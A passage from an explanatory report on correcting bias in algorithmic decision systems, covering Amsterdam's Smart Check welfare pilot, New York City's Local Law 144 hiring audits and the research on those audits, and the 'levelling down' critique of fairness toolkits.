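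A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations. The journalists could not establish why the bias reversed. The new weights may have overcorrected by cancelling a pattern in the old files that was weaker among the new applicants. Tests on past applications had not revealed the problem, but the live pilot did within three months.

### New York City's audit law

New York City relies on publicity to make employers correct their software. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues describe the city's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, as the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses certain hiring or promotion software must hire an independent auditor every year and post a summary online. It must also tell candidates that it uses the software and how they can request an alternative. The audit compares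 selection rates by race and sex, but the law sets no passing standard and doesn't require the employer to fix anything.

The law applies only if the software's output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or can overrule a human judgement. An employer can therefore decide that its own software isn't covered. Wright and colleagues found just 13 audit reports, and outsiders could not tell whether employers without one were breaking the law or were exempt.

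For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for more than a year and found 44 reports containing 116 audits. The reports covered about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500. Some of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on these issues, but the team published its data so others can check it.

In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one group's selection rate was below four-fifths of the comparison group's. The true share could be higher, because 83 per cent of the audits lacked data on the race or sex of some applicants. Up to 70 per cent of the ratios could have fallen below four-fifths if all of these applicants had belonged to the group in question, compared with 28 per cent if they had resembled the other applicants.

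Some audits contained little information about real hiring. The law lets an employer rely on data pooled from other companies, even if almost none of it comes from the employer itself. One audit used applicant scores produced by a random number generator. Although the law is meant to expose bias against minorities, it lets auditors treat the smallest groups as edge cases and leave out any that make up less than 2 per cent of the data. Auditors often left out Native Americans and Pacific Islanders.

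Enforcement was also weak. DLA Piper reports that the city agency reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The state comptroller, New York's chief auditor, looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The agency has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

### Making everyone equally badly off

A developer can close a gap between groups by improving results for the group that does worse or by worsening them for the group that does better. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call the second approach levelling down.

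To put numbers on their example of cancer screening, suppose software catches 90 of every 100 cancers in White patients and 70 in Black patients. Doctors lower the threshold for Black patients and catch 80, but also order more unnecessary scans. If they can't lower it further without an unacceptable number of false alarms, the only way to close the remaining gap is to miss ten more cancers in White patients. That would make the false negative rates equal without helping any Black patients.

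Fairness software can make results worse for one group without anyone intending it. A program set to equalise two groups' rates with the least loss of accuracy changes the cases where its predictions are least certain, and these occur in both groups. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran tutorial examples from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. Both toolkits narrowed the gap partly by making results worse for the better-served group. The researchers also cite a study of image recognition in which most methods reduced the gap by lowering the rate of correct detection in every group.

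One proposal is to set a minimum standard instead of requiring equal results, for example that the software must catch at least 80 per cent of cancers in each group. Developers can then improve the worst results and have no reason to worsen the best ones. They should also publish each group's rate, because the gap alone doesn't show whether they narrowed it by levelling down, which means making results worse for the groups that had the best ones.

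The objection is strong for medical tests, where one patient's correct diagnosis doesn't deprive another of one, but weaker for jobs and flats. If an employer has 80 interviews to offer, a capable applicant from one group can gain a place only if somebody else loses one. Mittelstadt and colleagues object only to losses that help nobody, so their objection doesn't cover this kind of redistribution.

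### Data on race, sex and other protected traits

Most of these methods require a developer to know which groups people belong to, at least during training or testing. Many applicants won't say, as the New York audits show, and a database of ethnicity or illness could do harm if misused. The EU's Article 4a now permits some use of such data. Multicalibration can partly avoid the problem because it can use groups defined by ordinary facts such as payment history, but without ethnicity data nobody can check directly whether it has helped a particular ethnic group.

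Amsterdam let outside journalists test its model without giving them private files. They sent their code to the city, which ran it on the real data and returned only totals. The journalists had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. Even so, this was far more scrutiny than most public systems get. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its own welfare model flagged vulnerable groups too often.

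### Deciding not to use a system

Amsterdam's last correction was to end its Smart Check pilot. Any comparison of corrections should include stopping, but somebody still has to decide who gets welfare, a job or a visa, and those people may be biased too. Before Smart Check, Amsterdam's caseworkers had wrongly investigated women more often than men, so ending the pilot returned applicants to a process with a known bias. The city could not tell that summer whether the model or the caseworkers' screening was worse, because the model had completely replaced that screening and there was nothing to compare it with.

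In a better trial, staff and software would have assessed the same applications separately. Investigators would have checked the flagged cases without knowing whether staff or software had flagged them, along with a random sample that neither had flagged. The city could then have compared the errors in each group and the number of problems found.

Offices have alternatives to software besides unaided human judgement. A visa office can sort applications by travel history. A welfare office can check a random sample of cases, which spreads the burden evenly and produces fair data for a later model.

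Rejecting software is least obviously the safe choice in hiring, because human employers have favoured White names in paired audits, while several recent language models show no clear race gap. An employer with a well-tested model could do more harm by going back to unstructured reading of résumés. The case against software is much stronger when there is no trustworthy label to train it on, as with patrols for drug crime, or when a live trial shows no benefit. In Amsterdam, keeping the model would have meant investigating more people without getting noticeably better at finding the applications that needed investigation.
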